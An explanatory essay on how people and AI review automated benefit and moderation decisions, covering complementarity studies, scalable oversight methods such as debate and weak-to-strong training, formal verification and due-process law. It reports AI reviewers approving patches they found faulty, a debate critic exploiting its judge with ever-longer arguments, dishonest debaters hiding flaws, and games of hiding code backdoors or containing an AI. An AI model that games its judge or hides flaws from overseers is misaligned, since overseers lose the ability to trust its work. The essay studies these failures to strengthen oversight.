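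AI reviewers make some wrong comments because they lack information. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 32% of developers attributed incorrect feedback to unwritten knowledge about the project, and 28% to code or documents outside the change under review. More than half had given their AI reviewer instructions specific to the project or team. An AI reviewer in a benefits office would likewise miss what was said in a phone call that nobody had written up.

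Sometimes an AI reviewer finds the fault and approves the work anyway. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on software patches that looked plausible but were wrong. At high effort, the Haiku model accepted 28 of the wrong patches, and it named the defect in 16 of those reviews. A developer would have had to read the review, not just the approval, to learn about the problem. As with the fact-checkers, a team might do better to show developers the review without the verdict.

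AI assistance only works if people still read the material they review. Trębacz lists over-reliance by developers among the new risks of OpenAI's system. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a possible sign that human reviewers in public AI projects are paying less attention. They left fewer comments per thousand lines, both on code written with AI and on code written without it. The drop may have other causes, such as longer changes that contain more routine code.

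### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

An AI tool can improve a reviewer's work even when the two together perform worse than the tool alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, using standard deviations to compare very different tasks. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone.

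A lot depended on who was better to begin with. One group of researchers used the same setup for several tasks, including these two:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. Across all the experiments, combining people with AI produced a gain of 0.46 when people alone did better than the AI, and a loss of 0.54 when the AI alone did better. This is a problem for human review because institutions tend to automate decisions they think software makes better than their staff.

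Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update covering only generative AI. AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction for it. *AutoAnalysis* draws on 420 papers and finds a similar pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is promising, but it comes from comparing different experiments, so something else about those tasks may explain it.

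An agency that must by law have a person decide should care most about how much AI help improves on people working alone. If the person is there to catch the software's errors, the share of errors caught matters more, and other recent results on this are discouraging. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a model was lying. The AI models and the people were about equally accurate, but they were often right on different questions.

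| Raters' help | Overall accuracy | Right when the AI was wrong, without help | Right when the AI was wrong, with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, with reasons | 61.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Task split into parts by Gemini | 64.5% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Without help, the raters' overall accuracy was 62.5%, so neither method changed it much. An office that tracked only overall accuracy would not have noticed that its reviewers were correcting about two fifths fewer of the AI's errors. Gemini was supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on one set of questions it filled in 96% of the parts itself, so the raters had little to do except look over its answers.

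Shi and colleagues chose questions that both people and AI often got wrong, and they did not assign help at random, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a benefits office. But *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) had reported something similar a few months earlier. On questions where the AI was unsure, showing people its two best answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Nearly all the reliable gain came from questions where the AI's suggestion was correct.

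### When the person and the AI miss the same fault

A second check helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose an AI checker misses 20% of the benefits office's 200 wrong denials, or 40, and a caseworker working alone misses 30%, or 60. If their misses are independent, the caseworker also misses 30% of the AI's 40, so 12 wrong denials, or 6% of the total, get past both. If the AI's 40 misses are all among the caseworker's 60, all 40 get past both, and the two together catch no more than the AI alone.

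Most real cases lie somewhere in between. If a and b are the two miss rates and r is the correlation between the misses, then

share missed by both = a × b + r × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and AI models, and 0.60 between those of two AI models, Sonnet and Gemini. These figures come from quite different tasks, but they give an idea of the effect:

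| Second checker, missing 30% | Correlation with the AI checker | Wrong denials missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 12 |
| A person | 0.41 | 27 |
| Another AI model | 0.60 | 34 |

So an agency that multiplied its two miss rates could expect 12 missed errors and get 27. The caseworker would still catch 13 of the AI's 40 misses, while an equally accurate second AI would catch six. This assumes that she doesn't see the AI's results. If she sees that the AI found no errors, she will probably catch fewer.

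AI models seem to overlap partly because they are becoming alike. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine AI judges mark the answers of 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is justified, since good judges resemble good models, but a correlation remained for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, but on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

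Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The models are old and the test used multiple-choice questions, but the higher correlation between Sonnet and Gemini fits the trend. Using another company's model as the checker may therefore help less than one would hope. OpenAI instead uses the same Codex model to write and review code. The reviewer can at least run the code, which may reveal faults that the model would miss by rereading its own work.

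### Should the reviewer decide before seeing the AI's view?

If a caseworker decides before seeing the AI's advice, the advice can't influence her initial decision. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which requiring an initial decision reduced over-reliance on AI, and Shi and colleagues recommend testing this on cases where the AI is confident but wrong.

It isn't complete protection, because people can still abandon a correct first answer after seeing the advice, as some of the doctors did in the study of rare blood diseases. When the caseworker and the AI disagree, an agency could have a colleague settle the case without knowing which of them gave which answer, rather than asking the caseworker to reconsider.

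Deciding first also takes longer. If deciding a claim from scratch takes six minutes and checking a draft takes four, as assumed earlier, 10,000 denials would take 1,000 hours instead of 667, not counting the time spent on disagreements. That is probably too slow for routine use in most offices, but it may be worth the time when someone could lose their home because of a mistake.

A less demanding compromise is to show the caseworker the evidence, have her record a provisional decision, and only then reveal the AI's flags. Insight already works roughly like this in the hearing offices, where the writer finishes a draft before running the check. The drawback is the rewriting that its users complained about. An agency can also compare the provisional and final decisions on a sample of cases that experts have re-examined, and count how many mistakes the AI helped staff correct and how many sound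 decisions it led them to change.

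## Can people oversee AI whose work they cannot check themselves?

An AI that puts the payslip and the tax record side by side helps because the caseworker can then judge the case herself. She needed a colleague with accounting training to judge the self-employed claimant's business accounts, and she would have no colleague to ask if the software became better at reading accounts than any accountant.

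*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem of *scalable oversight* as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. The problem is most serious in training, where a judge much weaker than the model may reward wrong answers that look right, as in the experiments on RLHF.

"Scalable" here refers to the difficulty of the work, not the size of the caseload, but the two are connected. An agency that had good reason to trust its software on the hardest claims could review fewer of the software's decisions. Most of the proposed methods also use people's time mainly while developers are training the model, rather than when it is deciding claims.

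### Two AIs argue and a person judges

The best-known method is *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed as a way to train AI:

1. Two equally capable AIs, usually called Alice and Bob, see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A person reads the exchange and decides which of them said the most useful true things.
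4. The winner's reward is the loser's penalty, and developers train both on the result.

After training, developers can use the model's answers without running a debate. They can also train a second model to predict the person's verdicts, so that people judge only some of the training debates.

Irving and colleagues give an example in which two AIs, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination, because each AI has a reason to raise the most damaging objection to the other's answer.

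The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend a whole story, while the opponent needs to find only one weak point in it. If the claim is true, an AI does best by being honest, since an equally able opponent would expose a lie. Irving and colleagues say the claim has to be tested in each setting.

Short debates can in principle settle very large questions. Suppose Alice says there are exactly 78,498 prime numbers below one million. She must also say how many there are in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob picks a half he says is wrong. Alice then splits that half, and they continue. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

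Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge needs to read. In one version, Alice writes out every step of a calculation and Bob points to a step that he says is wrong. If the calculation has s steps, the judge has to read at most about

log₂(s) + 3

bits (yes-or-no pieces of information), which is enough to find the disputed step and check it. For a billion steps that is 33 bits. In the capacity inequality, L would hardly grow as the work became more complex. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited ability and that the judge never makes a mistake about the disputed step.

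### Flaws that neither AI can find

Real debaters have limited ability, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Suppose Alice defends a refusal with a 400-step analysis of the claimant's accounts. Bob has good evidence that the conclusion is wrong, but every step looks plausible and he can't find the faulty one. He loses, although both AIs may know there is a flaw somewhere. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it appeared in early experiments as well as in theory.

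*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes versions of debate that let Bob question a copy of Alice from earlier in the exchange. This makes it harder for her to change her story, but doesn't help if Bob doesn't know what to ask. Developers could also require Alice to write out a complete argument that a person could check at every point. For a large program, that would mean documenting how and why each piece of code works.

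*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's job instead. Alice, the *prover*, splits her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the *estimator*, gives each one a probability of being true rather than having to find the false one. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low, and they debate that smaller claim in the same way. If Alice has hidden a flaw so well that she can't locate it either, Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and she has no reliable way to show which probability is unreasonable.

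This protection also means that Alice can lose with a correct argument. Suppose her conclusion depends on ten independent steps all being right. If Bob gives each step a 99% chance, the conclusion has about a 90% chance, but if he lowers each to 95%, it falls to about 60%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *stable* if small changes like this don't greatly affect the conclusion. An honest prover is sure to win only if her argument is stable. She may make it more stable by adding overlapping evidence, such as many tests of the same program, so that no single step is crucial.

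The way the first version of the paper defined stability caused an error in its main theorem. Three new co-authors found and fixed the error, and the group published a corrected version in July 2026. The corrected theorem still covers only problems that an AI can divide into parts people can judge.

### Debate experiments up to 2024

Early experiments gave the debaters a document that the judge couldn't see. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two AIs argue for different answers to a question about a long story, which they could quote but the judge couldn't read. Weaker models acting as judges chose the correct answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% without a debate. Human judges chose it 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

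This result is encouraging, but the experiment tested only one kind of disadvantage. The judges lacked evidence rather than skill, so a debater could help them just by quoting the right sentence. They were in the position of a caseworker who can't open a tax record. The experiment didn't test whether debate helps a caseworker who has the accounts but doesn't understand them.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images, with weaker models standing in for human judges. On every task, debate did better than *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an answer chosen at random. Consultancy is fairly easy to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. When no document was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently do better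 than letting the judge answer alone.

### What newer experiments add

Two later studies tested debate on people with strong or mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose little-known developments in science and technology as topics, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Judges in both studies chose between two answers, so a guess would be right half the time.

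| Study | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both studies, but consultancy didn't. About half of Rahman and colleagues' judges who started with the right answer gave it up when the consultant argued for the wrong one. So an agency that shows a caseworker only the software's side of a case may be choosing the worse design.

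A judge who is right 57.6% of the time is still too unreliable to depend on for important decisions. Carro and colleagues got 65.3% accuracy from groups of people whose votes they weighted. They also say that the benefit carried over to related questions on the same topic, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. When AI models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

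The claim that lies are harder to defend may also hold least when judges are unsure, which is when they most need it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people talked to language models that argued for true or false positions. The models argued less successfully for a falsehood when the person was already confident of the truth, but truth and falsehood were equally persuasive when the person was unsure. These were conversations with a model, not debates, so an opponent might have restored the advantage of truth.

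An opposing debater doesn't remove the influence of rhetoric, however. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) wrote debates about detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side with jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or emphasis on whatever it had mentioned first. Among 369 judges, the rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This average includes both debates in which the rewritten side accused the culprit and debates in which it accused an innocent suspect.

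Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, which probably made the effect larger. But training would also favour tricks that work on the judge. We can't tell from the study whether the tricks would cancel out if both sides used them.

### Training a model by debate

Nearly all these experiments used debate to help a judge answer a single question. Google DeepMind has since tested debate for its original purpose, training models, in Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). A Gemini model was trained to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as its judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the model being trained also acted as a critic and earned a reward for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong.

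The researchers knew the correct answers but did not use them in either version of the training. Without a critic, the judge approved more and more solutions while fewer of them were correct. With a critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as it was at the start for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the correct answers. The two-point gain is small, but the stability matters more in practice because a developer who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

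In early trials, the critic's arguments grew longer until it won on almost every problem, including those the model had solved correctly. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they expect a critic to exploit the judge unless developers add some such restriction. That limit may suit mathematics problems with short answers better than a dispute about two years of business accounts.

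Some evidence suggests that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. In three pairs, the share of wrong answers that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points when a critic was added. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked less for itself once it had the critic's opinion. One good critique, much like those CriticGPT writes for programmers, gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

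Very weak judges may do better when AIs collaborate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AIs worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this raised the accuracy of the weakest judges by 6.3% on average, but stronger judges did slightly worse.

### Using simpler AI to judge harder work

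In 2018, Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, which builds up human judgement in stages. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the method as using reward models like those in RLHF to help train more capable ones.

A benefits agency might begin with a tool that finds the date and source of every figure in a claimant's accounts. Caseworkers can check this work, so their ratings are a sound basis for training the tool. With its help, they could judge a second AI that sorts payments into income and loans. With both tools, they might be able to judge a third AI that decides whole claims from self-employed people, although they could not have done so unaided.

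The method's weakness is that an error at one stage affects every later one. If the second tool always counts a brother's loan as income, caseworkers who rely on it will reward the third for doing the same. Even if errors were independent, five stages that each have a 95% chance of working would all work only 77% of the time. The agency would therefore need to test each tool against expert decisions before building on it. This is possible at the early stages but gets harder at the later ones, where the method is supposed to help.

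### Learning from a weaker teacher

Developers can try to train a model that is better than its supervisor, instead of making the supervisor stronger. In *weak-to-strong generalisation*, a weaker supervisor labels examples, and a stronger model learns from those labels despite their mistakes. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2023, using small models in place of human supervisors. When they trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, it performed at close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

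This is possible because the stronger model already knows a lot about the task. *DC-W2S* (2026) attributes the gain to the stronger model's better internal representations of the examples. Suppose tired caseworkers mislabel 10% of claims. Their mistakes follow no pattern, so the model may learn the rule they were trying to apply and make fewer mistakes than they do. But if the mislabeled claims are all from self-employed people, the model may learn that pattern too.

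A newer approach tries to remove bad labels before training. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a small set of examples with known answers to train a model that predicts which of the supervisor's labels are reliable. The stronger model then learns only from those labels. Each trained model can supervise the next, repeating the process. But somebody still has to know the right answers for the first set, and those answers have to cover the cases that supervisors get wrong.

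### How quickly does oversight fail as the gap grows?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on this. They treat oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger opponent, and rate both with *Elo* scores, the system used for chess players. If the overseer's score in a particular game is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

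p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

Equal scores give each side a 50% chance. If the opponent is 400 points ahead, the overseer wins about once in 11 games.

A model's skill at overseeing can differ from its general ability. Engels and colleagues assume that a model below some level of general ability is no good at an oversight game. Above that level, its skill rises in a straight line until it plays as well as anyone can. The important measure is how steep this line is for the overseer and for the model being overseen. When they had language models play a debate game, stronger models were better judges but no better at winning as debaters. When one model hid a fault in a program and another tried to find it, extra ability helped the model hiding the fault more than the one looking for it.

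They then studied chains in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the next overseer. Suppose an overseer has a 600-point advantage in the game over an opponent of equal general ability, but must oversee a system 600 points stronger in general ability. If each point of ability adds a point of skill in the game, the advantage disappears and direct oversight succeeds half the time. If the gap is split into three steps of 200 points, the overseer keeps a 400-point advantage at each step, so each step succeeds 91% of the time and all three succeed 75% of the time. Splitting the gap into four steps would slightly lower the total, because it adds another chance to fail. Without the initial advantage, direct oversight succeeds only 3% of the time, and a chain doesn't help.

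For a system 400 points stronger in general ability, the best chain in each of their games gave these estimates:

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side that is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one player with a secret role | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI contained | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the best, but a judge who tossed a coin would score 50%. The estimates generally fall in all four games as the gap grows, though in debate they can't fall much further because they are already close to 50%.

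These percentages are predictions from fitted lines, which can be misleading. In the Backdoor Code games themselves, even the strongest models hiding a fault did not succeed significantly more than 50% of the time against the weakest overseers, which is hard to reconcile with the 10% estimate. The calculation also assumes that the steps of a chain are independent, but AI models tend to make the same mistakes. The general pattern is therefore more useful than the percentages. A gap in ability that is manageable in one task can be hopeless in another, so developers should measure the abilities of both the overseer and the model it oversees in the task they care about.

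### Proofs that a small program can check

A very weak judge can already supervise a much stronger system in *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. People state the property in a precise *specification*, and an AI writes a proof that the program satisfies it. A *proof checker* then tests every step against fixed logical rules and rejects the proof if any step is invalid.

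The checker has no information about what the program is for, and it rejects any proof with a gap, however persuasive the argument. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again. The checker is also small enough for people to examine once and then use for any number of proofs. They then need to review only the specification, however long the proof is.

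Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's original proof ran to 129 pages, and experts took months to verify it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) reports that Claude wrote a 13-million-line proof for the proof checker Lean in 11 days. Lean checks those lines, so to trust the result, a mathematician only has to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean, including the definitions it uses, is Fermat's.

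A month later, Anthropic applied the method to ordinary software in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Working with the verification company Theorem, it had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. The specifications came from existing *fuzz tests*, which run a library on huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any crashes it. A fuzz test covers only the inputs it tries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes for 239 of these tests.

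Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines. Someone who read one line per second for 2,000 hours a year would need 25 years to read them all. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a news report in Russian, adds that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Nobody had to read this work, which AI produced far faster than people could have read it.

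But the proofs establish only what the specification states. These proofs show that the programs don't crash or misuse memory in a mathematical model of one type of processor and the Linux operating system. A library that returned the wrong answer without doing either would pass. Keles (2026) is optimistic about the technique, but also warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that formally verified systems can still have bugs. Specifications can require more than not crashing. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a tool for compressing data, follows its published standard. That was possible because somebody had already written down exactly what zlib should do.

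Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, say in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from proof writing to specifications, models and assumptions. Wayne (2026) likewise writes in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". If an AI also writes the specification, people have to review it at least as carefully as they once reviewed the code.

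### Would any of this work for benefits and moderation?

Some rules in a benefits decision are precise enough that software can be proved to follow them. One example is Australia's formula for reducing a benefit as fortnightly income rises. An agency could specify that formula and have an AI prove that the software applies it correctly to every possible income, which checking a sample of decisions could not show. The agency could also require the tax year on the record to match the year of the claim. Proof that the software enforces this requirement would rule out the fault in the imaginary housing office for every claimant.

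Writing the specification to match officials' policy wouldn't have saved the people in Robodebt, because the policy was to average income, and software can do that perfectly. A proof also can't show that the data is true. The tax record may have the right year and still list a job that the claimant lost in March.

Debate runs into the same difficulty with disputed facts. Irving and colleagues note that two AIs can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the coin stays hidden. Many benefit disputes are similar. Two AIs can't establish by arguing whether a man slept at his partner's flat four nights a week, or whether his brother expects the loan back. At best, the caseworker would learn from the debate which question decides the case, and she would then have to ask someone for the answer.

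Vague rules can also undermine debate, which is supposed to narrow a dispute to a point the judge can decide correctly. In moderation, the remaining question may be whether a post is sarcastic or hateful, and competent moderators can disagree about that. There may then be no right answer to reward, and training would teach the AI to predict a particular moderator's opinion. This could make decisions more consistent, but a platform shouldn't claim that it makes them more accurate.

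The prover–estimator version at least accounts explicitly for uncertainty, because unstable arguments lose. It therefore matters which side has to prove its case. A claimant gets the benefit of the doubt if the software has to prove that a refusal is justified, but she loses a doubtful case if the AI on her side has to prove that she is entitled. Robodebt did much of its damage by moving the burden of proof onto recipients, and an agency could repeat that mistake by making the claimant's AI the prover.

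Rahman and colleagues' experiment is the closest of these tests to real moderation, since platforms have to deal with false claims about COVID-19. But its judges had an easier question than moderators do, because they decided whether a claim was true, with scientific papers as the standard, rather than whether a post broke a platform's rules. They were still wrong about 30% of the time, on claims chosen to be hard. None of these experiments used claims for benefits.

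Each session also averaged about 11 minutes. The agency with 50 reviewers and 100,000 decisions a day could judge about 2,200 debates daily, compared with 4,000 ordinary six-minute checks. Using debate on routine decisions would therefore worsen the shortage of reviewers. It makes more sense for training the software, or for difficult appeals, where a claimant without a lawyer has nobody to argue her side.

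An agency could test whether it helps there without risking anyone's benefits by using old claims that independent experts have decided again. One AI would argue for paying each claim and another for refusing it. One group of caseworkers would see both arguments, a second only the software's reasons, and a third only the file. The agency should compare how many wrong refusals each group catches and how many correct decisions it overturns. It should also check whether the two conditions that Elasky and colleagues identified hold: the critic is better than the caseworker at spotting wrong decisions, and the caseworker still checks for herself after reading its argument.

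## Should review move from the single decision to the system that makes it?

The housing office's software compares this year's income with last year's tax record. Caseworkers can correct the resulting errors claim by claim, with or without AI, but the errors will recur every month until somebody changes the rule. Changing it would also protect claimants who would never have appealed.

Lawyers have argued for half a century that the system should be reviewed in this way. In 1974 the American law professor Jerry Mashaw, writing about what he called the management side of due process, argued that court-style hearings could not make welfare decisions accurate, fair and timely. His reasons were that few claimants ask for a hearing and that winning one does little to change how the agency decides the next case. He thought due process should require agencies to manage the quality of all their decisions.

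In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), Evelyn Douek similarly argues that regulators should concentrate on the choices a platform makes before any individual case arises, such as how confident its software must be before it removes a video. Regulators tend to picture moderators as judges, and so assume that letting each user appeal is the best way to hold a platform accountable. Douek prefers to call moderation "mass speech administration". YouTube's experience in 2020 supports her argument. The company chose to rely more on software, and appeals restored only a small fraction of the extra videos it removed as a result.

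Kate Klonick, another scholar of platform law, replied in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023) that it isn't enough to call some things "systemic" and others not. She compares systems thinking to studying an ecosystem, which includes both the ocean and the wave. On that view, an appeal is part of the system, and a platform that ignores appeals loses one of its few ways to learn that a rule is wrong.

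### The Mathews test and the cost of a hearing

American courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much process an agency owes someone. George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. According to the Social Security Administration's copy of the ruling, a state agency sent him a questionnaire about his health in March 1972. He answered that he had not improved, but the agency concluded from medical reports that he was no longer disabled, and his payments stopped. He could have had a hearing only after they stopped, and at the time that took more than a year.

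The Supreme Court held that this was constitutional. LexPlug's *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a case summary, lists the three factors that a court has to balance. Here they are for an imaginary American housing office whose software proposes to end 10,000 people's benefits, 200 of them wrongly:

| What the court weighs | In the housing office |
|---|---|
| The private interest at stake | Rent money for people who have little else |
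| The risk of a wrong decision, and how far another safeguard would reduce it | 200 mistakes, of which a caseworker's check would catch 60 |
| The government's interest, including cost and administrative burden | 1,000 hours of caseworkers' time |

The private interest is strong. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, six years before *Mathews*, the Court required a hearing before an agency could cut off welfare. Constitutional Law Reporter's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (2015) quotes the Court's reason that a welfare recipient is by definition destitute. Eldridge's benefit did not depend on need, so the Court in *Mathews* assumed that he could manage longer without it. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that the Eldridges had lost their home and were sleeping in one bed. Housing benefit depends on need, so *Goldberg* is the closer precedent. The Supreme Court has never settled whether first-time applicants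 have the same protection, though most lower courts have said they do.

Invented prices make the other two factors easier to compare. At $50 an hour, checking every file costs $50,000, or about $830 per mistake corrected. Suppose an auditor could find the tax-record fault for $20,000, and that it causes half the mistakes. Fixing it prevents 100 wrong decisions at $200 each, and more next month at no extra cost. Checking the remaining files would then catch perhaps 30 mistakes at about $1,650 each. If wrongly losing the benefit costs a family $3,000 in arrears and late fees, the audit and the file checks are both worth paying for, but the office should repair the rule first.

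The Court in *Mathews* reasoned about systems more than people usually notice. It said that procedures should suit the general run of cases, and it argued about error rates. Critics of the programme had pointed out that claimants won 58.6% of their appeals to a hearing. The Court preferred to count reversals as a share of all denials, which gave 12.2%, or 3.3% excluding those the agency had already corrected at reconsideration. All denials are the better denominator, but this calculation counts every uncontested mistake as a correct decision, as TikTok's early accuracy figures did.

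Soon after the ruling, Mashaw, in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, objected that the test stressed technique over value. A court can add up errors and costs without asking what due process is for. If part of its purpose is to make an official listen to someone before taking away her rent money, a lower error rate doesn't fulfill that purpose.

### The right to contest, and doubts about a human decision

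Kaminski and Urban (2021) defend the individual claim in *The Right to Contest AI*. They note that American proposals for regulating AI dealt mostly with whole systems and with checks before deployment, and they argue that people should also have a right to contest decisions. They model this right on due process and classify such rights in two ways. A right can be a precise rule (the agency must reply within 30 days) or a loose standard (it must take suitable measures). It can also be either purely procedural or substantive, with protections such as a ban on refusals based on out-of-date income. A substantive right would help our claimant much more, because a purely procedural one could end with an official confirming last year's figure.

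A right to contest a decision doesn't have to be a right to have a *person* decide. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, China, the EU and the United States among those that have endorsed a right to a human decision. In 2020 the law professor Aziz Huq doubted that there was a good general case for such a right and proposed an enforceable "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* adds that adding human review even to a simple algorithm "tends to generate more, not fewer, mistakes".

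That claim is too sweeping for benefits decisions. In the pooled experiments on people and AI, combining the two improved results where people alone outperformed the AI, and worsened them where the AI alone did better. A caseworker who can phone a claimant about the job she lost in March has information the software lacks. Calibration in the technical sense is also a weak guarantee. Software that scored every claimant at the average risk would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell them apart. Huq uses the term more broadly, to cover discrimination and privacy too, but somebody would still have to notice when a system fell short, and claimants are often the first to notice.

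### Aged care in Australia: a standard system that nobody could overrule

Australia has tried something close to system-level control without individual correction. Since November 2025, human assessors have had to enter information about older people into the Integrated Assessment Tool, whose algorithms set each person's home-care funding level and priority. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the assessors cannot legally replace a result, even one they consider clinically inappropriate. The health department argues that funding is limited and standard rules share it out consistently. This is a serious argument, because assessors with full discretion would presumably treat similar people differently.

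But some people who asked for a new assessment because their health had got worse received a lower classification, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The department had received 834 requests for internal review by mid-2026. An appeal may not help much either, because reviewers of such automated decisions can only order another assessment, after which the system decides again, according to an opinion piece critical of the process in The New Daily (2026).

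In 2023, the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a "clear path" to review for the people affected, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government*. It also recommended that departments explain their automation in plain language and open their business rules and algorithms to scrutiny. A separate recommendation, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, was to create or expand a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including for fairness and bias.

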